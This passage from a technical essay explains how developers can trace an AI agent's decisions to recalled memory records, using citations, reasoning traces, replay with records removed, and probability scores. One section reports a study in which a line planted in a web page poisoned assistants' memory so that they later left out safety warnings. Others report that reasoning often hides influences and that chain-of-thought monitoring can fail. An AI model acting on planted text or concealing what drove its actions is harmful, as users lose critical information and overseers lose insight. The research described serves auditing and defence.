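|---|---|---|---|
| Log read at once | 18.75% | 51.88% | 1.17 million |
| Walk through the graph | 38.13% | 54.38% | 1.88 million |
| Text search (MemTrace-OBS) | 46.25% | 53.75% | 0.30 million |

The type of error is the stage at which it occurred: the system never extracted the information, corrupted it in an update, deleted it, failed to retrieve it, or retrieved it and still answered wrongly. All three methods identify the type about equally well, so MemTrace's advantage is in finding the faulty operation. That is more useful to a developer, who has to know which prompt or function to change.

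The baseline was at a disadvantage because the logs exceed a million tokens and Deng and colleagues kept only the latest 600,000, so the text the model read could be missing a faulty early operation. This probably explains much of the gap on Mem0, where the baseline found 5% of the faulty operations, the text search 55% and the graph walk 59%. Mem0 is also the closest of the four systems to a store that rewrites its reflections. The text search did best on the system that stores plain chunks, at 87.5%, but that system never rewrites anything, so only the retrieval or the answer can be at fault. The graph walk found 7.5% of the faulty operations on EverMemOS.

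Results also depend on the model. With the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, no method found more than 14.2% of the faulty operations, so stronger models would probably improve on the 46.25%. Better source links help too. Deng and colleagues gave the graph walk the messages that the benchmark marks as evidence, and its score rose from 44.2% to 54.2% on the three systems that don't keep the conversation in the context. Adding a short description of how the memory system works raised it to 58.3%.

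Some of the faults in Mem0 resemble the April merge. In one, an update to a memory about a new tennis racket dropped the shop it came from, which was needed to answer a later question. In another, the system merged two visits to car shows into one. Both examples come from a report that GPT-5.4 compiled from MemTrace's findings, and Deng and colleagues warn that the report may contain small errors.

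They also used the findings to repair Mem0. MemTrace located the faulty operation in each failed case, and another program rewrote the prompts involved in it. After three rounds on three LoCoMo conversations, accuracy on the other seven rose from 59.08% to 66.70%. Without MemTrace, the same procedure lowered accuracy to 44.73%. That comparison somewhat exaggerates MemTrace's benefit, because the program without it had to rewrite all three of Mem0's prompts after seeing only the final answering step. For these repairs, MemTrace also had the marked evidence and a description of Mem0. Still, the gain suggests that a tracing method that is often wrong can help developers if they test the repairs on other conversations.

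A review of a single decision has no such safeguard, and it may also lack the correct answer, which MemTrace uses both to choose its starting messages and to judge the operations it inspects. Deng and colleagues tested doing without the correct answer only for choosing the starting messages. The eight messages included 70.3% of the marked evidence when the query contained the correct answer, 62.2% when it contained the system's own wrong answer, and 59.5% when it contained only the question. In the refund case, the developer can supply the correct action because the customer only asked where the parcel was. But if a customer complains that the agent wrongly refused a refund, the correct action may be in dispute.

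## What an agent says about the memories it used

The retrieval log left 15 records that could have prompted the refund, and provenance records show only where each of them came from. An obvious next step is to ask the agent which ones it used. It can cite their identifiers, such as "episode 2207", or write out its reasoning before it acts, such as "similar customers were pleased with a refund". It can also explain the action when someone asks later, as the finance manager might a month after the refund.

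The model generates all of these the way it generates any other text, by drawing likely words given its context. That process has no step for looking up which record raised the probability of the refund. The report may still be accurate, but establishing that requires an experiment.

### Cited identifiers

A developer can get citations by labeling the recalled records in the context and instructing the model to list the ones it used. The program can check the list against the retrieval log, which catches invented identifiers but doesn't show that the model relied on the cited records. The model may reach an answer from its training or from another record, then cite whichever record fits. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. It distinguishes a correct citation, which supports the statement, from a faithful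 one, which reflects what the model relied on. In the paper's tests with retrieved documents, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. They then copied four words of that answer to the end of another retrieved passage, a plot summary of a Batman television episode, and ran the model again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, even though the passage about Ledger was still in the context.

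The citation moved in this way for 9% to 15% of statements on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on web pages. The planted words caused all of these moves. The model always picked the likeliest next word, so without the planted words it would have had the original context and repeated its original answer. The earlier test had no such control and counted only answers that repeated the planted words, so its 57% isn't directly comparable.

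The experiment shows that a few matching words can lead the model to cite a passage. It is weaker evidence that the model did not use the passage it cited, since the planted words were in its input in the second run and may have contributed to the same answer. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. The agents' citations moved about as often, though the test could have missed differences of less than about seven percentage points.

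Jia and colleagues had a model cite the smallest set of stored memories it had used for each answer. To check these citations, they ran 154 tests in which they deleted a single memory and had the model answer again. The model had cited every memory whose deletion made the answer wrong, so recall was 100%. Precision was 65%, meaning that for about a third of the cited memories, deletion did not make the answer wrong.

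A made-up count with the same rates may help. Suppose the search returns 30 entries and the model cites 20 of them. Deleting each of the 30 in turn makes the answer wrong in 13 cases, and all 13 entries are cited ones:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{cited entries that mattered}}{\text{all entries that mattered}} = \frac{13}{13} = 100\%, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{cited entries that mattered}}{\text{all cited entries}} = \frac{13}{20} = 65\%$$

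The seven other citations may still be accurate. Jia and colleagues found that when deleting an entry during training left the answer unchanged, another entry usually held the same fact, so the model may well have used the deleted one. Asking for the smallest set causes the opposite problem. If an agent has three near-identical refund records in its context, it can follow the instruction by citing one, but the list then omits two that may have been just as influential.

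The 100% figure also needs some caution, because Jia and colleagues' standard deletion procedure chooses its target from the entries that the answer cited. If the 154 deletions followed that procedure, an influential but uncited entry could not have lowered the recall. They also deleted whole groups of entries at once, and the uncited entries had a small combined effect. Removing the entries that the search had returned but the model had not cited lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, or about two questions out of 104, compared with 12.4 points for removing the cited entries.

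These results may not carry over to an agent that is free to choose its actions. Jia and colleagues trained the model that manages the memory store, while a fixed DeepSeek model answered and cited. The LoCoMo questions ask for facts from a conversation, so the entry that states the fact is both the natural one to cite and the one the answer depends on. A record of a five-star rating could make an agent more generous without supplying a fact to cite. The agent might also have issued the refund because of its training, in which case it would be citing episode 2207 even though that episode had no influence on the refund. A test that scores answers as right or wrong would miss the effect of a record that raised the refund from €20 to €40.

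### Reasoning written before the action

Many current models write a passage of reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. The program draws the reasoning $r$ from the context $c$, and then draws the action from both:

$$r \sim P(\cdot \mid c), \qquad a \sim P(\cdot \mid c, r)$$

A recalled record can affect the action by changing $r$. It can also affect the action directly, because the model still reads $c$ when it acts. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful only if the prompt's influence on the answer passes through the written text. Reasoning that meets this standard may still carry a record's influence without naming the record.

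A model's reasoning affects its answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested three models on questions where their answers included a particular element more than 99% of the time. After the experimenters inserted hints into the reasoning, two Qwen models included the element in fewer than 15% of answers. DeepSeek-R1 included it in about 26% or 44%, depending on the kind of hint. Reading the reasoning is therefore worthwhile, but it doesn't establish how much of the context's influence appears there.

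To test whether a model reports what influenced its answer, researchers plant a cue in the context, confirm that it changed the answer, and check whether the model's text mentions it. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) used a stored memory as the cue. Five models answered 100 everyday questions that each called for critical information, such as a safety warning. The study changed one belief about the user and kept the question and the stored facts about the user the same.

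In one version, the assistant summarised a web page containing a line addressed to AI assistants, then wrote its own memory notes. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro always saved the line as the user's preference for short answers without warnings. Their later answers to unrelated questions left out critical information in 93% of cases for Gemini and 84% for DeepSeek, compared with 21% and 7% when the page had no such line. When asked where to put a generator out of the rain, Gemini answered "Under an eave or awning" and did not warn about carbon monoxide.

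Among the models that the planted line affected, 97% to 100% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. This is partly because the line ruled out caveats. When the line contained only a preference for short, simple answers, 78% to 96% of the incomplete answers still gave no sign. These figures concern the final answer, and a model could disclose a gap there without naming the memory that caused it.

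Cahyono used another model to judge whether the reasoning in separate runs contained a decision to leave something out because of the user. The table shows those results alongside the share of answers that lacked critical information.

| Model | Incomplete answers, neutral memory | Incomplete answers, memory of an anxious user who wants brevity | Reasoning that decides to omit something because of the user |
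|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 56% | 37–46% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 25% | 61–78% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 34% | about 1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 11–33% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 13% | about 1% |

The ranges in the last column cover memories of an anxious user with and without the wish for brevity. With neutral memory, only 1% of DeepSeek's reasoning contained such a decision, so finding one is good evidence that a memory about the user played a part. Finding none is only weak evidence that no memory did, because GLM's incomplete answers nearly quadrupled even though its reasoning almost never gave the user as a reason. Some of the influence may be missing from the reasoning text, since half of GLM's passages were 11 words or fewer and the reasoning of Gemini and GPT-6 Luna is available only as summaries.

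Longer reasoning does not solve the problem. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested whether written reasoning reveals the important influences whenever the model needs that reasoning to reach the answer. They used hard classification tasks and kept the cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the target answer without reasoning. They sampled responses with and without an attribute in the prompt, then calculated $R$, the minimum share of the target answers that depended on the attribute. This is the same arithmetic that earlier gave 60 of 70 refunds, or 86%. On a difficult medical diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses that needed reasoning, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

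Bürger and colleagues suggest how this can happen. A model might need written steps to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but take the patient's age into account without mentioning it. A refund agent could likewise need written reasoning to find the order and work out the amount, while the old ratings change its decision without appearing in the text.

To score a model, they take the share of target answers whose reasoning mentions the influence, divide it by $R$, and cap the result at 1. Suppose the reasoning mentions the old record in 30 of the 70 refunds. At least 60 refunds depended on the record, so the score is 30/60, or 0.5. The reasoning therefore omitted the record in at least 30 dependent refunds, but the calculation cannot identify which ones. Bürger and colleagues stress that such experiments don't establish whether the attribute influenced any single response, so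 even a score of 1 would not show that the reasoning behind the disputed refund can be trusted.

Models differ widely in how often they acknowledge a hint that changed their answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted six types of hint in 498 multiple-choice questions for 12 open-weight models. When a hint changed the answer, the rate at which the reasoning acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied by type of hint. Models acknowledged sycophancy hints, which play on a model's tendency to agree with the user, only 53.9% of the time. Young also reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

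Young's design follows *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, in which Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two leading models of the time. Young reports that when hints influenced the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young also describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If recalled memories follow the same pattern, the ones that help an agent will be the hardest to find in its reasoning. Newer models are not necessarily easier to check. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable, or less useful for predicting what the model does.

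### Explanations requested afterwards

When the finance manager asks why the customer got a refund, the program makes a new call to the model. The explanation $e$ depends on the question and on whatever text the program supplies about the earlier decision:

$$e \sim P(\cdot \mid c', a, \text{question})$$

Here $c'$ may differ greatly from the original context $c$. If the program kept the conversation but not the retrieved records, the model has to explain the refund without episode 2207. If the program searches the store again using the manager's question, it may supply records that played no part in the refund.

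Restoring the full context removes this problem, but the model now reads the action together with every possible reason for it. It can write an account that fits whether or not the reason it gives affected the action. A different model could do the same from the same transcript. The question can also suggest a reason that the model might not have offered otherwise, as in "Did the customer ratings affect your decision?"

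Fewer experiments have tested later explanations of recalled memories than written reasoning, but Young's results give some indirect evidence. In a count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning passages acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. Text written for a reader can therefore omit an influence that the model mentioned in its reasoning. A developer who saves only the agent's replies loses many of the acknowledgments that its reasoning might have contained.

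A reviewer can still use an explanation by treating it as a prediction. If the agent says it gave the refund because the delay was long, it should give refunds less often when the delay is shorter and still give them often when the old records are removed. The reviewer can also ask the agent to explain a refund from a run in which episode 2207 was absent. If the agent gives the same explanation, that explanation is not evidence that the record mattered.

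### Self-reports as leads

Self-reports are easy to collect and anyone can read them, while experiments on memories take many runs. Suppose testing each of the 15 records takes 100 runs, or 1,500 in total. If the agent cited three of them, a developer can test those first in 300 runs. Jia and colleagues run deletion tests only on cited entries and give full credit only to those whose removal changes the answer. Written reasoning can also suggest a cause nobody had planned to test. For example, if the agent remarked that similar customers were pleased, a developer would know to look at the ratings in the records, whereas a citation would identify only the records as a whole.

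Researchers disagree on how much weight an agent's own account should carry. Xu and colleagues count a memory as acted on if the agent explicitly says it prompted an action, and they put memories that the agent merely mentions in a separate category. *DRIFTLENS* (2026), which measures how memories shift a model's reasoning, is stricter. Its human annotators may not count a mere mention as an influence, only cases where the reasoning would have been different without the added text.

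The looser rule is good enough for a developer choosing which record to test first. The finance manager needs the stricter one, because the agent may sincerely cite a record that changed nothing. If the cited records made no difference, the developer should test the uncited ones next, since only the retrieval log can rule out a record without a test.

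## Removing a memory and running the agent again

If the refund agent cited episode 2207, a developer can test the citation by restoring the agent to its state before the refund, removing the episode and running the agent again. Removing one memory while keeping all the others is called leave-one-out removal. It measures influence directly, but the result depends on what replaces the removed memory and on how many times the agent runs.

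### Restoring the decision

For the refund, the procedure has five steps:

1. Restore the recorded state just before the refund, with the same instructions, customer message, earlier steps, recalled text, model release and temperature.
2. Swap the real tools for stand-ins that return recorded results, so that no replayed refund goes out.
3. Run the agent from that state $n$ times, each with a new random seed, and count the refunds, $k_1$.
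4. Take out episode 2207, change nothing else, run the agent $n$ more times and count the refunds, $k_0$.
5. Estimate the influence as the difference between the two rates, $k_1/n - k_0/n$.

Step 3 repeats the run with the episode present because the logged run is a single sample, and the developer chose it for ending in a refund. The repeats also help check whether the original state was restored properly. If the agent almost never issues the refund in these runs, either the original refund was a fluke or the restored state lacks something that influenced it.

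*Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on agents that keep what they learn in text files. Their world starts with 12 blocks, enough for two towers. To build more, an agent has to make blocks, which it can do by throwing a rock hard enough. The experimenters erased every mention of this technique from one agent's files and gave the edited and intact versions five one-hour runs at each of four goals. The edited agent built two towers on average, compared with six for the intact version, and its scores on the other three goals did not change. Those goals are a useful control, because an edit that damaged the files more generally would probably have lowered those scores too.

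The experimenters erased the knowledge everywhere it appeared, so the agent could not use a remaining copy. The result therefore shows that the agent relied on the written technique, but not which entry it relied on.

### What fills the gap

Deleting episode 2207 only from the context leaves its slot empty. If the developer deletes it from the store and searches again, the search may backfill the slot with another well-rated refund, and the refund rate could stay the same. That result helps a developer decide whether to purge the record, but it would mislead a reviewer who wants to know what the record contributed.

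Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, measured how often neighbouring entries make up for a deleted one. They used a model trained to look up facts in a database instead of storing them in its weights. They asked it each question with the database intact, with the fact and all its alternative wordings deleted, and with the same deletion and the search switched off. With the search off, the model gave the deleted answer in only 0.11% of 12,228 tests. With the search on after the deletion, the rate ranged from 0.7% on the model's original database to 13.6% on one they filled with decoys, such as an entry naming Washington, D.C. as the seat of the United States government. Accuracy on the decoy database was only about 33% before the deletion, so neighbouring entries preserved a good part of it.

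These percentages are for facts in a database and won't carry over to an agent's episodes. An ordinary model would also know many of the answers without any search. But the comparison shows why a replay should log what the second search returned. Without that log, a developer who sees no change cannot tell whether the removed record had no effect or a similar record took its place.

Leaving the slot empty avoids bringing in the neighbouring record, but it shortens the context and moves the later records up, and either change might affect the agent. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think length matters. In its tests, agents with access to a developer's files carried out 20 routine jobs that could expose passwords. Exposures became more common in all seven combinations of model and platform when the researchers padded the agents' memory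 with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless notes about other work. Length may not be the only cause, because the notes mentioned configurations and services. Removing a single refund record also changes the length far less than the padding did.

To hold the length steady, a developer can put something else in the slot:

- A blank record keeps the labels and the position but has no content. The agent may react to the oddity of an empty entry.
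- An irrelevant record of similar length, perhaps about a shoe size, keeps the context looking normal. Its own content could still sway the agent, so it is better to try several.
- A neutral version of the same record drops only the rating, so a small effect would not clear the rest of the record.

Replacing text can change an agent's behavior whatever the new text says, so the test needs a control. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) describes one for robots whose controllers take their recent history as an input. At a fixed moment, the experimenters replaced a robot's history with either the same history or one from an episode with the opposite target, keeping the current input the same. Both replacements use the same procedure, so any change caused by putting the same history back comes from the swap and not from the content. With the opposite history, each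 controller succeeded in 0 of 48 attempts and went for the other episode's target in all 48. This is better evidence than failure alone, because a controller disrupted only by the swap would not be expected to pick that particular wrong target every time. In the refund case, the developer could remove episode 2207, paste it back unchanged and check that the refund rate returns to its old level.

Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, starts from the other end, with no memories in the context, and adds one. The method scores the model's answer with no memory, with the memory, and with an altered copy of the memory:

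$$\text{utility} = s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{none}}, \qquad \text{stability} = s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{altered}}$$

It keeps a memory if its utility is above zero and its stability is at least zero. The second condition is meant to reject memories that help only through a quirk of wording. But as defined, it accepts a memory whose whole benefit disappears in the altered copy, because that gives a large positive stability. It rejects only memories whose altered copy does better than the original. Adding a record to an empty context tests whether the record is sufficient, while removing it tests whether it is necessary. Srivastava's scores also depend on knowing the correct answer, and the two sides in a disputed refund may not agree on what that is.

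### Sixteen refunds in twenty runs

Suppose episode 2207 is the only one of the five recalled records that mentions a refund. The developer runs the agent 20 times with that record in the context and 20 times with it deleted and its slot left empty.

| | Refund | No refund |
|---|---|---|
| With episode 2207 | 16 | 4 |
| Without it | 9 | 11 |

The rates are 0.80 and 0.45, so the estimated influence is 0.35. Its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary if the developer repeated the whole experiment, is

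$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{20} + \frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{20}} \approx 0.143$$

An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side:

$$0.35 \pm 1.96 \times 0.143 \approx 0.07 \text{ to } 0.63$$

The interval excludes zero, so the episode probably made refunds more likely in this state. But it barely excludes zero. If the agent had not issued two of the 16 refunds, the interval would have run from −0.05 to 0.55. The data fit an episode that adds 7 refunds per 100 conversations, which a developer might ignore, about as well as one that adds 63, which a developer would fix. With 100 runs in each condition and the same rates, the interval would narrow to between 0.22 and 0.48.

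If a developer tests all 15 candidate records and none of them has any influence, an average of 0.75 records will still have an interval that excludes zero. A record that stands out in the first round therefore needs a second round of fresh runs. The developer should report the second estimate, because the first is likely to be too high.

These runs put the chance that the customer's actual refund depended on the episode between 44% and 69%. The agent gave 16 refunds with the episode and 9 in 20 runs without it, so at least 7 of the 16 (44%) depended on it. Only 11 of the runs without the episode ended without a refund, so at most 11 of the 16 (69%) can have depended on it. More runs would make the two limits more precise but would not close the gap between them, because no run ever happens both with and without the episode. Both limits are imprecise here, and the 95% interval for the lower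 one alone runs from about 4% to 67%.

So the finance manager can learn that the episode made refunds more likely in that conversation, but may or may not have caused this refund.

Rerunning the agent with the seed from the log still leaves the result subject to chance. Removing the episode changes the probabilities, so the same random draws produce different words, and the result holds only for that seed. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the program always picks the most likely next word, gives one nearly repeatable answer per condition, but it can hide a change in probability. If the episode raises the chance of a refund from 55% to 95%, the agent may well issue the refund in both zero-temperature runs, and the episode will seem to have had no effect. The results are also not perfectly repeatable. Jia and colleagues deleted memories that had never reached the model, so the text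 it read was identical before and after in 500 pairs of tests. Accuracy at temperature zero still shifted by 0.1 points, which they attributed to noise in the commercial service that judged the answers.

### How many runs a small effect needs

For memories that matter only a little, Jia and colleagues calculated how many trials a removal test requires. On LoCoMo's own questions, removing the part of the conversation that supports an answer raised the share of wrong answers only from 1.3% to 5.2%, mostly because similar passages filled in. That is an effect $\delta$ of 0.039, smaller than the 0.05 error rate $\varepsilon$ that they assumed for the judging. They allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a real effect, each of which corresponds to a $z$ value of 1.645:

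$$n \geq \frac{(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta})^2\, \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{\delta^2} = \frac{(1.645 + 1.645)^2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{0.039^2} \approx 340$$

The effect is squared in the denominator, so half the effect takes four times as many trials.

An agent that varies from run to run would need more runs, because the formula assumes that errors are rare and that the baseline rate is already known. When both rates are estimated from samples, $p_1(1-p_1) + p_0(1-p_0)$ replaces $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the refund rates with and without the memory. For rates of 0.80 and 0.45, the developer would need 36 runs in each condition. With only 20, the 95% interval would include zero about three times in ten even though the effect is real and large, so a removal test that finds no effect in 20 runs rules out very little. To detect a shift of 0.039 in an agent that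 issues refunds about half the time, the developer would need roughly 3,500 runs in each condition, or 56,000 in total to screen all 15 records against a shared baseline.

### Questions built to have one source

Jia and colleagues avoid most of this computation by writing questions for which a single removal should show whether the memory mattered. They need a test that takes little compute because they use the results to train the model that manages the memory store, and each training session produces about 37 decisions about what to store.

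After each session of a conversation, a language model picks out facts and writes questions about them, called probes. Each probe is based on a single turn of the conversation, called the source turn. The answering model then attempts each probe three times. It must fail with no conversation to read, which excludes questions it can answer from its training. It must succeed with only the source turn. It must fail again with everything except the source turn, which excludes facts that also appear in another turn. Between 51% and 59% of the probes pass all three checks.

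| Questions | Wrong after removal of the source turn | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo's own | 5.2% | about 340 |
| Written probes, one check | 71.5% | 1 |
| Written probes, all three checks | 98.7% | 1 |

The third check selects questions for the same property that the middle column measures, so a high figure is expected. However, the 98.7% comes from a retest that used the majority verdict from three new answers. Verdicts from a model in another family also matched the checks on 93.5% of 200 probes. The questions therefore seem to depend on their source turns fairly reliably, not only when they were selected.

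The figure applies to removing a turn from the conversation. During training, the system instead deletes an entry from the memory store, searches again and has the model answer again. Although the questions were designed to have one source, this deletion turned a correct answer into a wrong one in only 68% of cases. Duplicate entries created by the memory system account for most of the rest.

The results feed into a scale of evidence for each entry:

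| Evidence from a probe | Credit |
|---|---|
| The search never returned the entry | 0 |
| The search returned it and the answer was correct | 0.3 |
| The correct answer also cited it | 0.6 |
| Deleting it made the correct answer wrong | 1.0 |
| A wrong answer cited it, and deleting it made the answer right | −1.0 |

If deleting an entry changes nothing, the entry keeps its credit of 0.6. This is sensible because the entry could be irrelevant, or another entry could hold the same information. The credits only rank the evidence, so 0.6 does not mean that the entry raised the chance of the answer by 60 percentage points. Three other spacings of the scale gave almost the same final accuracy.

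The training results are good evidence that deletion provides useful information beyond logs and citations. The trained system answered 70.2% of 975 test questions correctly when credit came only from retrieval and citation, and 77.5% when credit also included the deletion results. When Jia and colleagues randomly shuffled the top credits among the cited entries, accuracy fell to 70.5%. So the gain came from knowing which cited entries had mattered rather than from larger rewards.

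They then checked the credits against a test that takes more computation. For 300 memory operations, they replaced a write or a merge with no action, replayed the rest of the conversation with the same seed and settings, and compared the final scores. The rank correlation between the credits and these score differences was 0.72 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). It was 0.78 for writes and 0.61 for merges. Some of the mismatch comes from two effects that deleting an entry from the finished store would miss. In 12% of cases, a later merge made up for the loss of an early write, so the write's credit was too high. In 7%, an early write gave later merges something to attach to, so its credit was too low.

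A correlation of 0.72 is good enough to train a model over thousands of operations, where errors partly cancel, but it is less reliable for judging a single memory. Using the replay results instead would have reversed the training signal for 8.7% of the sampled operations.

The larger obstacle for the refund is that the developer can't rewrite the customer's message so that only one record bears on it. The developer could invent test conversations in which episode 2207 is the only reason to give a refund, and a single removal in each might then be informative. Those tests would show what the episode can do, but the developer would still need repeated runs from the recorded state to learn what it did in the recorded conversation.

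### Single pairs of responses

Two other designs run the model once in each condition and rely on language-model judges to interpret the difference.

*ConMem*, from October 2026, uses such pairs to decide whether a system should store a memory. In its opening example, a user asks for a restaurant for a vegetarian colleague, and the system notes that the user is vegetarian. Before storing a memory, the method generates three future requests: one where the memory should help, one where it should make no difference, and one where circumstances have changed and using it would be a mistake. The model responds to each request with and without the memory. A judge that cannot see the memory reads the two responses in random order and picks the better one. A separate auditor reads the memory and both responses and decides whether the memory made a substantive difference. The memory gets credit for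 an improvement only if the judge prefers the response written with it and the auditor attributes the difference to the memory.

The method uses an auditor because two responses can differ for reasons unrelated to the memory. The full method matched users' own decisions about what to store in 75.2% of 1,079 cases, compared with 55.1% without the auditor. However, the auditor only judges from reading two texts. Generating several responses without the memory would show directly how much the responses vary on their own. Users also wanted to keep 72.2% of the memories, so a system that stored everything would match their decisions almost as often as the full method. Because all three requests are invented, the method can't show whether a memory shaped an action the agent has already taken.

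Al-Tawaha and colleagues, in work from May 2026, compare an agent that has its full memory with one that has none. Their main subjects are office assistants that handle email. They save a copy of the memory store after every 200 interactions and test the same 40 requests on each copy, without letting the tests add anything to it. They attribute an unsafe response to memory under three conditions:

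- a judge flags the response written with memory;
- the judge clears the matching response written without it;
- the unsafe content matches something in the recalled text.

An appendix describes the second condition as an optional check, though the main text makes it part of the definition.

The matched run guards against blaming memory for problems caused by changes in the work. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran assistants through an Enron employee's mailbox, unsafe responses accumulated over time even for the assistant without memory, because the mail became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. Someone with only the timeline might have blamed the growing memory store. With the requests held fixed, the share of unsafe responses attributed to memory still generally rose as the store grew, reaching 30% to 50% for some memory designs on invented mail. Some of the requests were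 chosen because they had caused trouble in a pilot, so these percentages are not estimates for an ordinary office.

When a single response with memory is compared with a single response without it, a judging error can look like an effect of memory. In one case, a student asked about a waiver, and the assistant wrongly confirmed it both with and without memory. The judge flagged only the response with memory, so the method attributed the error to memory. Human reviewers checked 855 pairs, including 161 in which the judge's verdicts had implicated memory, and agreed with 81 of those 161. They found no cases that the judge had missed, so the published rates are better read as upper limits.

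This comparison cannot show which record mattered, because it removes all the recalled records at once. Matching text gives the developer a candidate, but if three recalled notes contain the same private detail, the match won't show which one the agent used. For the refund, running the agent without its memories is still an easy first test. If the agent issues 16 refunds in 20 runs with its memories and 2 in 20 without them, memory mattered, and the developer has five records left to test. If it issues 16 in both conditions, the records as a group made no visible difference, but an old reprimand for over-refunding could have cancelled out the effect of episode 2207.

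## Estimating influence from the model's probabilities and internal signals

Testing the 15 candidate records by replay, at 100 runs each, takes 1,500 runs of the agent. A developer who can see the probabilities the model assigns to text needs only 16 calculations, one with the original context and one with each record removed in turn. Each calculation gives the probability the model assigns to the refund that the agent already issued. The agent does not act again, so randomness in its choice of action does not affect the result.

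### Scoring the recorded action

At each position in a text, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. To score a recorded action, the developer gives the model the context followed by the text of the action, and reads off the probability of each token in the action. If the action consists of tokens $a_1, \dots, a_T$, its log-probability in context $c$ is

$$\log p(a \mid c) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(a_t \mid c, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

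The model can compute all these terms in one pass over the text, which is much faster than writing an action token by token. The developer then removes a record and scores the same action again.

Probability-based methods require access to the probabilities that the model assigns to text the developer supplies. Many commercial services return only the text that their model generates, or give probabilities only for that text, so most of this research uses models with public weights. Methods that use the model's attention or gradients need the weights themselves.

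The developer also has to choose which tokens to score. The full text of the refund includes a message to the customer, so a record that affected only the tone of that message would change the score. Scoring only the name of the refund tool avoids this. If the agent picks a tool without writing any reasoning first, the temperature-adjusted probability of that name is the refund rate that repeated runs estimate.

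If the agent wrote reasoning, the recorded reasoning is part of the text before the tool's name. If that reasoning contains "so I'll refund this parcel", a refund is nearly certain with or without episode 2207. The score then measures only the episode's direct effect and misses any influence that passed through the reasoning.

Log-probabilities can also make a negligible influence look large. A record that raises the chance of a refund from 0.001 to 0.002 raises the log-probability by 0.69, and so does one that raises the chance from 0.4 to 0.8. If influence is measured as a difference in probability, as it has been so far, the second record has 400 times the influence of the first. A developer should convert log-probabilities back to probabilities before deciding which record to repair.

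### Adding the context one piece at a time

Qian and colleagues divide an agent's history into components, such as a user's message, a recalled memory or a tool's output. They reveal the components to the model in order and score the recorded action after each one. The gain of component $i$ is the change that it brings:

$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_{i-1})$$

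The gain depends on what comes before the component. For example, suppose the context contains only the instructions, episode 2207 and the customer's message, and the scored text is the name of the refund tool. The made-up figures below use the refund rates from the earlier replay, 0.80 with the episode and 0.45 without it, and assume that text order does not change the final probability.

| Order | Text added | Probability of a refund | Gain |
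|---|---|---|---|
| Episode before message | Instructions | 0.0010 | – |
| | Episode 2207 | 0.0011 | 0.10 |
| | Customer's message | 0.80 | 6.59 |
| Message before episode | Instructions | 0.0010 | – |
| | Customer's message | 0.45 | 6.11 |
| | Episode 2207 | 0.80 | 0.58 |

The gains add up to 6.69 in both orders, but the episode's share is nearly six times larger when it comes last. In the retrieval log's order, the model reads the episode before any customer request, so the episode hardly changes the chance of a refund. Removing it from the finished context would still cut that chance from 0.80 to 0.45. A component's gain equals the effect of removing it only when that component comes last.

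Qian and colleagues keep the original order because an agent's steps build on one another. That is reasonable for a tool result that arrives halfway through a task. But the prompt template alone often determines where a recalled memory appears, and a developer who moved the memory block below the customer's message would get a different gain. One response is to use Shapley values, which average over many orders.

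Within the components that score highest, Qian and colleagues then score each sentence $s$. The drop measures how much support the action loses without the sentence, and the hold compares the sentence alone with the whole context $c$ up to that component:

$$\text{Drop}(s) = \log p(a \mid c) - \log p(a \mid c \setminus s), \qquad \text{Hold}(s) = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid c)$$

They rank sentences by the sum of the two. The term for the full context cancels, which leaves

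$$\text{Drop}(s) + \text{Hold}(s) = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid c \setminus s)$$

So the ranking compares the sentence alone with the full context minus that sentence. The following example shows how this could work for the three sentences of episode 2207, placed after the customer's message. The refund probability in the full context is 0.80.

| Sentence | Refund probability without it | Refund probability with it alone | Drop | Hold | Sum |
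|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Late parcel." | 0.78 | 0.0002 | 0.0 | −8.3 | −8.3 |
| "Gave full refund." | 0.60 | 0.0010 | 0.3 | −6.7 | −6.4 |
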